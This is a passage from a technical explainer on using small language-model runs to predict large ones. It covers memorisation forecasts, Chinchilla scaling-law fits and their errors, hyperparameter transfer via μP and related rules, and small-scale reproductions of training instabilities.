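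| Smaller model | Precision | Recall | Chance that the largest model memorised a sequence the smaller one did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 1.3% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 0.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 0.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 0.3% |

The last column follows from the other two and the overall memorisation rate of 1.62 percent. If the 70-million-parameter model has memorised a sequence, the largest model almost certainly will too. If it hasn't, the risk falls only from 1.6 to 1.3 percent, so the test gives the developer almost none of the reassurance they want. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model fails to memorise a fifth of the sequences that the largest model memorises, and training it takes more than half the compute of the full run.

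Early checkpoints of the large model are not much better at predicting what it will memorise. About 16 percent of the way through training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised half of the sequences it had already seen and would have memorised by the end. That share rose to 71 percent when training was 58 percent complete, and to 92 percent when it was 86 percent complete. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher figures for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, so older summaries may be too optimistic.

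Biderman and colleagues also compared how well small models and partial runs predict what the full model will memorize, at equal compute. Below about 1 percent of the full budget, larger models were better predictors. Above about 10 percent, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use the budget without exceeding the full run's token count. They suggest placing sensitive text early in the data so that a short trial run will include it.

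The results were similar with 64 matching tokens required instead of 32, and with the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text. Both checks cover only one model family. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trains a separate model to predict memorisation from the context. Prediction was easier for larger models and for text they hadn't memorised, but the paper doesn't test whether what a small model memorises can be used to forecast what a large one will.

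It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from size. Two 12-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds might memorise somewhat different sequences, and a smaller model could not realistically be expected to match either one better than they match each other. Pythia has only one run at that size, but its repeated runs at 410 million parameters and below could give a first estimate of how much the seed matters.

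## How is the loss of a large training run predicted from small ones?

Researchers can use small models to forecast a large model's pretraining loss much more accurately than the passages it will memorise, which small models predict poorly. The loss is an average over a great many tokens, so the quirks of individual passages largely cancel out, and it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. To make a forecast, researchers train small models of different sizes, fit a formula to their losses and use it to calculate the expected loss of the large run.

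### The formula

The most widely used formula is the one Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in their Chinchilla paper:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

$E$ is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because no model can predict with certainty whether a stranger's letter will open with "Dear" or "Hello". The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the second and third terms shrink. If $\alpha$ is 0.34, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by about 21 percent and does not change the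 other two.

A computer fits the constants by searching for the values that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. *Skaling* (2026), a comparison of several such formulas, measures closeness with the Huber loss, which gives outlying runs less weight than squared error does.

The small runs also have to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, $D$ is always $20N$, so the second and third terms both become powers of $N$ and are hard to separate in the fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to models trained on Wikipedia. The fitted value of $A$ was 4.26 million when tokens increased in proportion to parameters, and 239 when the ratio varied.

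The formula describes ordinary training runs and is inaccurate outside them. It gives an infinite loss for a model with no training data, but an untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. It also implies that extra parameters always help, but a very large network trained repeatedly on a little text can get worse at predicting new text.

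### Splitting a compute budget

The formula also gives the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens. With $C = 6ND$, a fixed budget leaves $D = C/(6N)$, and the loss depends on $N$ alone:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero. Multiplying that derivative by $N$ and substituting $D$ back in gives

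$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

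If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. If $\beta$ is larger, parameters should grow faster than tokens. When compute is split optimally between the two, the loss above $E$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

### A worked prediction

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla result, recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' precise constants from comments in the original paper's source files. The irreducible error $E$ is 1.6934. For the model-size term, $A$ is 406.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.3392. For the data term, $B$ is 410.7 and $\beta$ is 0.2849.

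For Chinchilla, $N$ is 70 billion and $D$ is 1.4 trillion. $N^{0.3392}$ is about 4,770, so the second term is 406.4 / 4,770 = 0.085. $D^{0.2849}$ is about 2,890, so the third term is 0.142. The predicted loss is 1.6934 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
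| 280 billion | 350 billion | 0.053 | 0.211 | 1.958 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.102 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

The losses in the first two rows differ by only 0.037, but a developer who kept the proportions of the first row would need about 2.8 times the compute to match the second. With these constants, ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above $E$. Forecasts therefore have to be accurate to a few hundredths to be of much use for choosing between designs.

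The last row shows the optimum according to the formula with these constants, which is 59 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues, who also used two other methods, chose 20 for Chinchilla. The loss differs by only 0.003 between the two ratios because the curve is almost flat near its lowest point, so a fitted law can be almost right about the loss and still be wrong by a factor of three about the best ratio.

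The replication refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs and estimated $B$ at 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard error of 1,293. The error is large partly because raising $B$ and $\beta$ together gives nearly the same curve over the range of the data, so neither constant can be interpreted without the other. For the same reason, rounding the original $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted loss for Chinchilla by 0.021, more than half the difference between the first two designs in the table.

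*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* examined another possible source of error. The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues reported don't match those calculated from their models' dimensions with the standard formula. Refitting the law with three versions of the counts didn't change the main conclusions.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Two years before Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla paper, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI concluded from small runs that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and comparatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues blame the earlier advice for the undertraining of models such as GPT-3 and Gopher, which were trained on little text for their size.

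Later work traced the disagreement to how researchers ran and analysed the small experiments. Pearce and Song (2024) emphasised the choice of which parameters to count, which matters most in small models. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted those in the embedding tables.

The models that Lourie and colleagues designed by hand show how large this effect can be. By their count, which includes the output table, the largest model is 78 times the size of the smallest. The weights in the layers alone grow by a factor of 2,048, from 98,000 to 201 million. Each model trains on about 32 tokens per parameter by the first count, so compute rises about 6,100-fold. Model size therefore grows as $C^{0.5}$ by the first count and as $C^{0.88}$ by the second. Someone who extrapolated from the second count would put far too much compute into parameters.

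Porian and colleagues (2024) found two further causes. One was warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. At a small compute budget, larger models train for fewer steps, so a warm-up of fixed length takes up more of their training and the best model size looks smaller than it should. This effect disappears at large budgets, so the best size seems to grow too fast with compute. The other cause was tuning. Settings that suit one model size work less well for others, which changes the slope of the fitted curve.

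Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. This is consistent with the explanation above. The constants can absorb a change in the definition of $N$, so the formula fits the losses about equally well whichever definition is used. But the exponents change, and so does the recommended model size.

### Predictions checked against large runs

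Developers have tested such forecasts on full-size models. The DeepSeek forecast mentioned earlier, for a 67-billion-parameter model, used runs with a thousandth of that model's compute. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) claims an accurate forecast from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus an irreducible error to the smaller models' losses, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It published neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, so outsiders can't reproduce the forecast.

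Delphi, a suite of models from the open project Marin, is the best-documented recent case. The developers chose a series of compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and trained models of several sizes at each. They plotted the lowest loss at each budget against compute and extended the curve to larger budgets. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, they registered a forecast of the final loss before a run of 10²³ FLOP, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the actual loss.

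Expressing a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss can make the forecast look better than it is, because much of the loss is irreducible. It is fairer to compare the error with the drop in loss between the small runs and the large one. With the Chinchilla constants, multiplying the compute by 300 to reach 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 1.99. An error of 0.2 percent of the final loss would be 0.004, or about one percent of that drop. Delphi's figures will differ because it uses different data and a different tokenizer, but its forecast was very good by this standard.

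Registering a prediction in advance matters because researchers who already know the result can keep adjusting a fit until it matches. Marin also released the models and the data behind its graphs, along with larger runs repeated with several seeds.

Tests on Hoffmann and colleagues' data are less encouraging. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law to 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of larger models with an average error of 1.34 percent. At a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.027, not much smaller than the difference in loss between the 70- and 280-billion-parameter designs above. A formula that lets the slope change with size reduced the average error to 0.79 percent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the standard formula to data from the same source and found that its predictions became less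 accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew, even though the formula fitted well when the largest runs were included.

Some of the difference from Delphi may come from the runs themselves. The public version of Hoffmann and colleagues' data comes from digitised records and gives only the parameters, tokens and loss for each run. Without the learning-rate schedules, nobody can tell which runs were poorly configured. Delphi's developers adjusted the settings at each size by a fixed rule and needed to predict only the best loss for a given budget.

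A law can also fail because the data changes between the small runs and the large one. High-quality text is scarce, so a larger run may have to repeat it, and seeing a token for the fifth time reduces the loss less than seeing a new one. The standard formula counts both equally. *InfoLaw* (2026) trained models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures of better and worse text with repetition. At high compute, the standard formula predicted lower losses than the larger models reached. A law that accounted for quality and repetition remained accurate up to 7 billion parameters.

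### Tuning the small runs

All these laws describe the loss of a well-configured model. A small run with a bad learning rate has a higher loss than it should for its size, and the excess distorts the fitted effect of size. To measure how much this matters, Lourie and colleagues trained models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters (including the output table but not the input one), fitted the law to them and tested it at 268 million.

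They trained on FineWeb-Edu and drew the settings at random. The learning rate ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the batch size from 64 to 4,096 sequences. They also varied the length of the warm-up and four other settings. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four small sizes and 64 at the largest.

To get several training lengths from one run, the researchers kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and saved eight checkpoints. From each checkpoint they trained a short branch in which the learning rate fell almost to zero, as it would at the end of a normal run. They then fitted the scaling law to the lowest loss at each combination of model size and training length, leaving out the two shortest lengths because the law fitted them poorly.

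With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the points were too scattered to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 settings but extrapolated poorly, and only 256 settings gave an accurate law. Trying 256 settings at each of the four sizes takes about a third of the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run, not counting the extra branches.

Their main fit, which used all the settings they had tried, missed the best losses at 268 million parameters by about 0.0045 *bits per character*. This measure divides the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, so it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. If a token averages four and a half characters, the error is about 0.014 in the usual loss per token.

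Other refinements improved the law, but it held without them. Choosing the best settings separately for each training length halved the squared error on the test models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut that error by 98 percent. Forcing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal helped slightly at 268 million parameters but hurt at the sizes just below.

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 percent chance of including at least one such setting at the smaller size and a 73 percent chance at the larger. Even a loss that close to the best is not accurate enough for fitting the law, since 0.1 bits is more than twenty times the law's error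 at 268 million parameters.

These percentages depend on the ranges searched. A researcher who starts with sensible defaults will probably need fewer than 256 tries, though defaults taken from large models may not suit a tiny one.

Lourie and colleagues explain the trend through the *effective number of hyperparameters*, which counts the independent ways of changing the settings that still affect the loss near the best configuration. Batch size and learning rate, for example, might count as one if changing either can make up for changing the other. This number, $\gamma$, fell towards one as models grew. If chance differences between runs are negligible, the expected gap between the best of $M$ random tries and the true optimum shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$. In their example, a search that takes 100 tries when $\gamma$ is 2 takes about 14 when it is 1 and about 860 when it is 3.

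### Why distant forecasts still fail

Even when the small runs are well tuned, a scaling law becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. If the irreducible error were known exactly, the logarithm of the remaining loss would fall along a straight line as the logarithm of model size rose, and extrapolating would mean extending that line. A small error at one end of the data would tilt the line, and the resulting error in the predicted loss would grow with distance from the data.

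The appendix by Lourie and colleagues gives the size of the effect. For $K$ measured sizes, let $u_j$ be the logarithm of size $j$, $\bar u$ their average and $u_*$ the logarithm of the target size. An error at size $j$ reaches the forecast multiplied by

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}$$

If each of four model sizes is double the last and the target is double the largest, the multipliers on the measurements, from smallest to largest, are −½, 0, ½ and 1. An error at the largest size therefore carries over in full to the prediction, while an error at the second-smallest has no effect. For a 70-billion-parameter target, the multiplier would be about 4 for the 34-million-parameter measurement and about −3.5 for the 4-million-parameter one.

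The same reasoning suggests doing more tuning runs on the smallest and largest models than on those in between, because precision matters most at the two ends, especially at the largest size. Lourie and colleagues derive the best number of runs for each size but haven't yet tried the plan in practice.

In practice, the irreducible error is also unknown, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that estimating it adds uncertainty linked to the slope. A made-up example shows why small runs can't determine its value. Suppose two laws both assume that tokens grow in proportion to parameters, and both predict the same loss at 4 and 32 million parameters, but one has an irreducible error of 1.7 and the other 1.5.

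| Parameters | Loss if $E$ = 1.7 | Loss if $E$ = 1.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.700 | 4.700 | 0 |
| 11 million | 4.149 | 4.153 | 0.004 |
| 32 million | 3.700 | 3.700 | 0 |
| 256 million | 3.033 | 3.013 | 0.021 |
| 2 billion | 2.589 | 2.540 | 0.049 |
| 16 billion | 2.293 | 2.215 | 0.078 |
| 131 billion | 2.095 | 1.992 | 0.104 |

Within the range of the small runs, the laws' loss predictions differ by at most about 0.004, so a little noise can hide which law is right. At 131 billion parameters they differ by 0.104, nearly three times the gap between the 70- and 280-billion-parameter designs in the worked prediction.

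The curves that Lourie and colleagues fitted to independent samples of runs diverged beyond the data because the estimates of the irreducible error, $E$, varied wildly, even with 128 runs per sample at each of the four small sizes. As the model grows, the other two terms shrink towards zero, so a comparison of two designs at a size far beyond the data becomes a comparison of two noisy estimates of $E$. When Lourie and colleagues tested where to place a network's normalisation layers, the predicted winner at very large sizes depended on whether the two designs had to share the same irreducible error.

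### Are models under 100 million parameters too small?

Margaret Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found many of them hard to reproduce. Lourie and colleagues report that the survey judged laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable, and they reply that those models were poorly tuned. Their experiment supports this fairly directly, since results from the same small models yield no law with 4 settings and an accurate one with 256. It doesn't prove that the earlier laws failed for that reason, because those studies also differed in how they counted parameters, scheduled the learning rate and fitted the formula.

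*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides another test in the disputed range. It fitted a different law, which allows for repeated data, to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, though the paper describes the result as a clean transfer. Predictions with that much error may still show roughly how much extra data would help, but the error is far too large for choosing between similar designs. The test was hard because some models went through their data 64 times, and the error was about 5 percent even on the runs used for fitting.

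The survey's warning still makes sense for very large runs. The test by Lourie and colleagues covers an eightfold increase in parameters, or about 64 times the compute. The Delphi forecast covers a larger gap but starts from larger models. At 20 tokens per parameter, its smallest compute budget would suit a model of about 160 million parameters, and a budget 300 times below the final run would suit one of about 1.7 billion. A direct test would be to train well-tuned models of 4 to 34 million parameters on Delphi's data and measure how closely they predict the loss of its 25-billion-parameter model.

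## How are training settings carried over from small runs to large ones?

Trying 256 combinations of settings is practical on a model with 4 million parameters but not on one with 70 billion, so developers have to infer the settings for a large run from small runs. Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so slightly wrong settings do less harm. Copying the settings unchanged can still ruin a run, because the best learning rate depends on the size of the model. Some researchers redefine the settings so that the best values stay the same at every size. Others measure how the best values change with size and fit a formula to the trend.

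### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers divide each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether its gradient is large or small.

The network computes each number inside a layer of width $n$ as a sum of $n$ products, $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where the $x$'s come from the layer before. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. The usual parametrization offsets this growth by starting each weight at a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$.

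The weight changes from a training step don't cancel in the same way. Which way each weight moves depends on the input it multiplies, so the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and every weight moves by $\eta$, the sum can change by as much as $n\eta$ in a network of width $n$. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 0.26 at width 256 and 4.1 at width 4,096, or 16 times as much.

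In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best learning rate for small image classifiers shifted roughly tenfold as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. The rate that suited the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest or made its training diverge. The best rate also shifted with width in transformers trained with Adam.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network is only a partial solution. The embedding table is a look-up that involves no sum over the width, so a training step has the same effect on it in a narrow network as in a wide one. A rate low enough for the layers of a very wide network would leave its embeddings almost untrained.

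### Maximal update parametrization

Yang and colleagues therefore give each part of the network its own rule, and they call the set of rules *maximal update parametrization*, or μP. In the table, $m$ is the large model's width divided by the small model's. The last two columns show an example in which the width grows from 256 to 4,096, so $m$ is 16, and the learning rate at the smaller width is 0.001.

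| Part of the network | Variance of starting weights | Learning rate (Adam) | Typical starting weight at $m = 16$ | Learning rate at $m = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 0.001 |
| Weights inside the layers | divided by $m$ | divided by $m$ | a quarter | 0.0000625 |
| Output table | divided by $m^2$ | divided by $m$ | a sixteenth | 0.0000625 |

The usual parametrization also divides the variance inside the layers by $m$, but it divides the output table's variance by $m$ rather than $m^2$ and keeps every learning rate the same.

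Inside the layers, each sum now has 16 times as many terms, and each weight moves a sixteenth as far. The total change is 4,096 × 0.0000625, or about 0.26, the same as at width 256. The same calculation applies to updates of the output table.

The output table needs smaller starting weights for a related reason. A training step also changes the hidden state that the table takes as input, and the direction of that change depends on the output weights, so the products add up here too. With 16 times as many terms, the usual rule makes the weights a quarter the size, so the output would change four times as much. Making the weights a sixteenth the size keeps the change the same as in the smaller model.

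μP also modifies attention. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers, a *query* and a *key*, entry by entry and adding up the products. The usual design divides this sum by $\sqrt d$, which is right for unrelated lists. Queries and keys become correlated during training, so μP divides by $d$.

### How well the settings transfer

The largest test by Yang and colleagues used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. They then searched for good settings on this small model and copied them to the large one. The search took 7 percent as much compute as the full training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on a suite of tests as the original 13-billion-parameter model.

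The researchers report two flaws in their comparison. The rerun handled token positions differently by mistake. The μP run also diverged so often that they switched it to 32-bit arithmetic, while the rerun used 16-bit. Some of the gain may come from these differences.

Their smaller experiments provide better evidence that μP itself matters. They tuned a 13-million-parameter version of BERT and transferred the settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683 with these settings, compared with 1.731 with well-tuned published ones. Training diverged when they copied the small model's settings without μP, both here and in two translation experiments.

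Nobody had a theory of why settings transfer so well from small models to large ones. The small model must be wide enough that its best settings no longer change with width, but its loss must still be well above the large model's, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked from a width of about 256, with at least 4 layers and 5,000 training steps.

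Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, measured how tuning on too small a model affects a larger model's loss. The best learning rate for a 58-million-parameter model slightly raised the loss of a 483-million-parameter one, while a rate tuned at 136 million parameters caused almost no increase. *u-μP* (2024), a variant of μP, reduces the compute needed for tuning, since a sweep of the learning rate can replace a search over all the settings.

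### Adding layers

The width rules don't cover depth. Each layer adds its result to a running hidden state, so a deeper network makes more additions. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each addition by $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and compare $\alpha = 0.5$ with $\alpha = 1$. They also multiply the learning rate inside the layers by $L^{\alpha-1}$, so that rate doesn't depend on depth when $\alpha = 1$.

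The argument for $\alpha = 1$ starts from a layer with two weights multiplied together. When a training step changes both weights, part of the effect is proportional to the step size and part to its square. In a network with $L$ layers, the first part is of order $1/L$ and the second of order $L^{\alpha-2}$, so the ratio of the second to the first is $L^{\alpha-1}$. This ratio is the same at every depth when $\alpha = 1$, but when $\alpha = 0.5$ it shrinks eightfold between 2 and 128 layers, so the deep network learns differently from the shallow one on which the settings were tuned.

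In short runs of 300 million tokens, the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers only with $\alpha = 1$. In runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the exact learning rate mattered much less, but $\alpha = 1$ still gave the lowest loss. For models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding tables, $\alpha = 1$ used 11.8 percent less compute than μP at the best shape and 34.4 percent less in a very deep, narrow model with 179 layers.

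Mlodozeniec and colleagues dispute that $\alpha$ has to be 1. In their experiments, the learning rate transferred across depth with $\alpha$ set to either 0.5 or 1, and 0.5 gave a slightly lower loss in the largest model. They also found mistakes in how Dey and colleagues had set a small constant in Adam's formula, and Dey and colleagues have since corrected them. The mistakes may explain the disagreement, but the two groups also used different architectures and data.

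### Longer runs and larger batches

A large run usually trains on more tokens than a small one, with more text in each batch. If the batch grows by a factor $m_B$ and the number of training tokens by $m_D$, Mlodozeniec and colleagues multiply every learning rate by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_B}{m_D}}$$

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a higher learning rate. In experiments, the best learning rate roughly halved when the number of training steps quadrupled.

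In the example above, the wide model has 256 times as many parameters in its layers if the depth stays the same, so keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters takes 256 times as many tokens. If the batch grows 16-fold, the learning rate is multiplied by the square root of 16/256, which is ¼. It falls from 0.001 to 0.00025 for the embedding table, and from 0.0000625 to about 0.000016 inside the layers.

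*Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, needs its own correction. The usual version of AdamW multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting, so when μP divides $\eta$ by 16, it also weakens the decay 16-fold. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, the learning rate transferred well only if the decay did not depend on the learning rate. The width rules of Dey and Mlodozeniec's groups achieve this by multiplying $\lambda$ by $m$, which leaves $\eta\lambda$ unchanged. The 2025 paper argues that this correction is a central reason transfer works in practice. If so, reasoning about update size explains only part of μP's success in long runs.

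These rules let researchers tune far more settings than they could on a large model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave 13 kinds of component their own settings in a 50-million-parameter model. A model with one set of settings for the whole network needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. They then transferred both setups to a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. The separate settings still helped, but the speed-up shrank to 27 percent. It isn't clear whether the gain fades with size or the transfer is imperfect.

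The way the learning rate changes during a run is harder to carry over. The same researchers tested 4,842 schedules and picked the best for each of five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run.

### Fitting a formula instead

The alternative is to keep the usual parametrization and predict the best learning rate from a trend. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this for *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer in these models contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

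They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters in total at a range of learning rates. For each size, they drew a parabola through the losses to find the best rate, and used another fitted curve to estimate the losses of longer runs. The result was

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.22}\, D^{-0.35}$$

where $\eta^*$ is the best learning rate. Doubling the parameters lowers it by 14 percent, and doubling the tokens lowers it by 22 percent. The square-root rule would lower it by 29 percent for twice the tokens. An earlier study by Bjorck and colleagues found exponents for the tokens between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size, so no single exponent seems to suit every setup.

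Zhou and colleagues then compared their formula with a version of μP extended to mixture-of-experts models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each method on 500 billion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. The model trained with the formula scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and the μP model scored 42.2 percent. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6 percent. The formula also did better with a 12-billion-parameter model. These results are evidence against one adaptation of μP, and the researchers caution that they may not apply to models without experts.

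They found almost no benefit from giving four parts of the network their own learning rates, which seems to contradict the 27 percent speed-up. But they tuned only the learning rate, and only for one part at a time. They also treat loss differences of up to 0.01 as negligible. Using the Chinchilla constants, a difference of 0.01 at this scale would correspond to roughly 10 percent of the compute, so they could have missed a modest gain.

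Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, tested μP on ordinary transformers. μP kept the best learning rate stable as the models grew, but it did not lower the loss compared with the usual parametrization. Their models, like many recent ones, rescaled the queries and keys before attention compared them. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, attention scores grew with width only when they removed this rescaling. Newer architectures may therefore have solved part of the problem μP was designed for.

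### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

That rescaling began as a remedy for failed training runs. Several teams had found that large models became unstable with settings that worked in smaller ones, but few researchers had the resources to reproduce these instabilities. Wortsman and colleagues showed that two of the instabilities also occur in small models if the learning rate is high enough.

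They trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, on about 13 billion tokens each, with seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They measured how much the choice of rate matters by averaging the gap between each run's final loss and the lowest final loss, and called this average the *learning rate sensitivity*. A run that diverged was assigned its starting loss. For example, if two rates gave final losses of 3.0 and 3.1 and a third diverged from a starting loss of 10.4, the gaps would be 0, 0.1 and 7.4, and the sensitivity would be 2.5.

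The first failure is the growth of *attention logits*, the scores that a head gives to earlier tokens. The head converts these scores into shares of its attention. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 percent. If both scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the first token gets over 99.99 percent. The head then attends to almost only one token, and training can hardly change this because small changes in the scores barely affect the shares. Dehghani and colleagues saw this problem in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so doubling the size of both quadruples the score. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this causes the growth.

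The remedy, *qk-layernorm*, rescales every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. Small models trained without it also diverged at high learning rates, and the highest safe rate fell as models grew. Adding it allowed even the 1.2-billion-parameter model to train successfully at a rate of 0.3, hundreds of times the rates usual for large models.

The second failure affects the *output logits*, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. It converts a score $y_i$ into a probability by

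$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't stop all the scores from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, the scores became very negative late in training.

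The developers of PaLM, a large Google model, had dealt with this by adding a penalty called *z-loss*, equal to $0.0001 \times (\ln Z)^2$. The penalty is a negligible 0.0001 when $\ln Z$ is 1, but if $\ln Z$ drifts to −100, the penalty rises to 1, which is large beside a typical loss of about 3. The penalty also worked in the small models. Without weight decay, the failure appeared at every size tested, but weight decay alone prevented it in the larger models.

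Even with qk-layernorm, learning rate sensitivity rose with model size, and it rose faster with depth than with width. Lourie and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they used a different measure. They count how many random settings come close to the best, while a few disastrous runs at very high learning rates can dominate the average used here. Both findings can hold, because a large model can have many good settings and still fail badly outside them.

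### Forecasting trouble from trends

Researchers can also look for warning signs at ordinary learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 steps, for several model sizes and learning rates. Every run in which this score exceeded about 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the score's growth with model size and used it to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without qk-layernorm would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

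The threshold came from runs that had already failed, so the researchers tested whether a small model alone could have revealed it. They forced the attention scores of a 10-million-parameter model up to chosen maximums. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no layers.

A second trend exposed a problem with a common default. Adam adds a small constant, $\epsilon$, when it divides by the gradient's typical size, so the update is roughly

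$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon}$$

times the learning rate, where $g$ is the gradient. Normally $\epsilon$ is too small to matter. But gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest runs they approached the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. A gradient of that size produces only half the intended update, and one a hundred times smaller produces about 1 percent of it.

In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-15}$ reduced the loss, while raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training diverge. Few developers would use such a high learning rate, so the problem is probably milder in practice, but lowering $\epsilon$ takes no extra compute.

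### Failures that small runs can miss

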